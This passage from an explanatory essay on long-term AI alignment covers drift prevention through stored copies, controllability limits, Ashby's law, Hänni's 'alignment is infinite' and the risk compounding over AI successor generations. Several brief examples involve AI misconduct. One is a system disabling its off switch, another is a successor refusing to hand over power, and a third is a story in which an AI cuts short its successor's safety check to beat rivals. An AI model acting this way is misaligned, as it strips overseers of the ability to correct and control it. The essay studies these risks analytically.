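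The main proposed remedy is to keep an unchanged copy of the original system and consult it about difficult cases. The copy has had no time to drift, and it only needs to learn the facts relevant to the decision. Several copies would each receive those facts in a different order and then vote, because how the facts are explained can influence the verdict. Copies that have learned less could also question those that have learned more, and object if the more informed copies have abandoned a principle.

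Voting among copies of a system protects against random drift, but not against a flaw in the original. If each copy misjudges 10% of cases and the copies err independently, a majority of eleven is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But if the same 10% of cases mislead every copy, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time.

A less informed copy may also object only because it doesn't know enough. Finnveden and colleagues accept that the goal determines whether a change counts as drift or as a proper response to new information. An institution whose top priority was preventing drift could avoid every case its copies disagreed about, or even stop all technological and philosophical progress so that no new cases arose. This would prevent any change in its values, including improvements.

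### A finite controller in a more complex world

Remmelt Ellen thinks that no control system of this kind could keep an AGI safe in the long run. His *Fundamental Controllability Limits* describes a field of research into limits that would apply to any method of controlling an AGI. His own argument, which he credits to Forrest Landry, is roughly as follows.

1. To keep its effects in line with its goal, an AGI must observe the world, predict what its actions will do, compare the results with the goal, and correct any differences.
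2. Its hardware is finite and affects a far more complex world, so it can track only a small share of its own physical effects.
3. Some of the effects it doesn't track grow large before it can correct them.
4. Effects that happen to help machinery survive and multiply become more common, much as in evolution.
5. Machines thrive in conditions that would kill people, so these effects eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for humans.

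The idea behind the second step is similar to the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. A regulator faces D possible disturbances and has R possible responses, and each combination leads to some outcome. If different disturbances always lead to different outcomes under the same response, then there will be at least D/R different outcomes, however the regulator chooses its responses.

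Here is a case with four disturbances and two responses:

| Disturbance | Outcome of response 1 | Outcome of response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | a | b |
| Second | b | a |
| Third | c | d |
| Fourth | d | c |

The regulator can reduce the possible outcomes to a and c by alternating between the two responses. It can't reduce them to one, because some response must handle at least D/R of the disturbances, and by assumption each of those leads to a different outcome.

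A finite AI can sometimes control a world more complex than itself, because people rarely need a single exact outcome. The weather, the number of guests and the position of the windows can affect a room's temperature in astronomically many ways, but a thermostat that can only turn the heating on or off can still keep the room between 19 and 21 degrees all winter. The exact temperature and the movement of the air still vary, as Ashby's law requires, but this variation doesn't matter to the people in the room. A regulator needs at least one response to each disturbance that keeps the important outcomes within limits, and a way to pick that response in time.

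It doesn't need a model of everything either. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a theorem under the title *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, but they proved only that the simplest of the best possible regulators always responds in the same way to the same state of the system. A thermostat can meet this condition with a "model" that only distinguishes cold from warm enough.

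Ellen's third step raises a more serious difficulty, because some small disturbances do grow. Control theorists have shown that, in simple cases, if a deviation multiplies by a factor a between corrections, the controller must receive more than log2(a) bits about it each time to contain it. A deviation that doubles every minute therefore requires slightly more than one bit a minute, and a hundred separate ones require slightly more than a hundred. But if the information arrives ten minutes late, the deviation is already 1,024 times as large, and the controller may no longer be able to contain it.

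A finite controller can therefore cope if the growing deviations that matter are few enough and it detects them early enough. Ellen would have to show that an AGI can't meet these conditions. Showing that some of its effects go untracked isn't enough, because the same is true of a person who walks across a room and disturbs countless molecules of air.

One reply to his fourth step is that an aligned AGI would notice that machines were evolving in a harmful direction and prevent it. For example, factories could build every new machine from a checked blueprint, so that accidental changes in one machine didn't pass to the next. Ellen answers that this assumes the control he argues is impossible, and that checks on the stored code can miss physical changes in the hardware. The human body has a similar problem with cells that multiply at its expense. It usually keeps them in check for decades,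 but many people eventually get cancer. The comparison suggests that control can last a long time without being permanent. This is a weaker conclusion than Ellen's, but still a concern for anyone who wants permanent safety.

Ashby's law is more worrying when the disturbances come from an intelligent opponent, who can look for one that the regulator has no response to. An off switch is valuable because it is a single response that works against many kinds of danger, including ones nobody has thought of. If a system disables the switch, its overseers might need a separate response to everything the system could do.

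### An endless task

A system might keep its goal perfectly and apply it well, yet still act on a goal that people have outgrown. In *alignment is infinite*, Kaarel Hänni (2025) argues that the task of dealing with this kind of change never ends. He uses the term "big alignment problem" for the task of making things go well while people or machines keep finding better ways of thinking, forever. He believes no protocol written in advance could do this even remotely well.

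Hänni's main reason is that people can seldom understand a new way of thinking before it is in use, or nearly so. He finds it hard to imagine a bright person in 1900 identifying the internet as something that needed managing, let alone understanding it well enough to manage it. Mathematicians have used axioms since Euclid, but Gödel and others discovered some of the most important facts about them only two thousand years later. Hänni expects the same of many future developments, so people will have to keep working out how to handle them as they arrive.

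He distinguishes this from small alignment problems, which are finite and, he thinks, solvable by people. One is to create something smarter than present-day humanity that is fine to create. Humanity next year would qualify, he says, because it will have learned more. Another is to end the current period of high risk from AI, which he thinks people could do by understanding the danger and banning AGI. The big problem is therefore no reason to give up on taking the next step safely.

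Hänni's point is that nobody could write down in advance everything there is to learn about alignment, and more memory would not change that. Suppose people recorded what they learned in a library that grew by a terabyte a year without end. The library would always be finite, and after ten billion years it would hold about 8 × 10^22 bits, far less than Bekenstein's limit for a single kilogram of matter.

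One objection is that a finite method might be enough to produce all the later thinking, just as a short program can list every theorem of a formal system if it runs forever. Hänni replies that a method good enough to keep up would have to go on reinventing itself, so he wouldn't call it a fixed protocol. He admits that this notion needs to be more precise. As it stands, it makes his thesis hard to test, because if a finite program succeeded, he could say that it had developed rather than followed a protocol. It also makes his thesis compatible with a finite program that starts the process.

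*AGI and Lock-in* describes institutions that pursue one goal for millions of years. This is compatible with Hänni's claim, which concerns agents that want to keep becoming more capable. He accepts that alignment need not be endless for an agent that is content to stop, and an institution that halts all progress to protect its values is close to that case. Finnveden and colleagues also suggest a more attractive option, an institution that resists every change except those from sources it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The US Constitution works somewhat like this. Its original 4,500 or so words and 27 amendments have guided an open-ended series of decisions because each generation has continued to interpret them.

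Hänni's argument counts most strongly against the hope that AI systems could solve alignment once and for all. He thinks that would happen only when mathematics and technology were finished too. He concedes that someone could accept his argument and still expect AI systems to do alignment research indefinitely. He objects to that plan because very little in such a future would be meaningfully human, which is a separate issue from whether the plan could work.

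### Alignment that each generation renews

If alignment work never ends, even a small risk at each stage can add up. *Alignment Might Never Be Solved, By Humans or AI* points out that an AI that builds a more capable successor has an alignment problem of its own. If each successor has a 99% chance of sharing its predecessor's goal, the chance that the original goal survives falls below one half after 69 successions, and to about 0.004% after 1,000.

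However, failure isn't inevitable over an endless series of generations if the risk falls fast enough. If the risk starts at 1% and halves with each generation, the total risk never exceeds 2%, even over infinitely many generations. But if it is 1% for the first generation, 1/2% for the second, 1/3% for the third and so on, failure is certain in the end, although the first million generations have an 87% chance of getting through. The risk from random storage errors falls quickly with only a few extra copies, but nobody knows how to make the risk of mistakes about values fall at a similar rate.

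These calculations treat every failure as permanent. One commenter on the essay favours weak alignment, in which successive systems don't accept unlimited correction but still cooperate to some extent, including when handing over power. Democracies rely on something similar, since voters can tolerate a bad government as long as they can replace it. Suppose one generation in 100 turns out badly, and one in 1,000 of those refuses to hand over power. The risk of permanent failure is then one in 100,000 per generation, and the cumulative risk reaches 50% after about 69,000 generations.

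Under weak alignment, values can still change a lot through many small steps. Each generation might accept its successor even though the first would reject the hundredth. If each step moves the values one unit in a random direction, they will typically be about ten units from where they started after 100 steps. If every step goes in the same direction, they will be 100 units away. Consulting a stored copy of the first generation would reveal the change, but people would still have to decide whether it was an improvement.

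Competition is another obstacle to renewal. In a story from the essay, an AI has a reliable way to check its successor, but the check takes two days. The AI discovers 1,193 copies of a rival system that build successors without much checking, and calculates that they will overtake it unless it releases its own successor within two hours, so it cuts the check short. The rivals' carelessness ruins many of their successors, but the cautious system still has to compete with the ones that work.

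Another commenter replies that if messy models are too hard to align, nobody should build them. The essay's author answers that some models are easier to understand than others, and that insisting on the clearer ones may hold developers back for a very long time. If all developers accept this, they can keep renewing alignment at each step, but if only some do, they may fall behind the rest.
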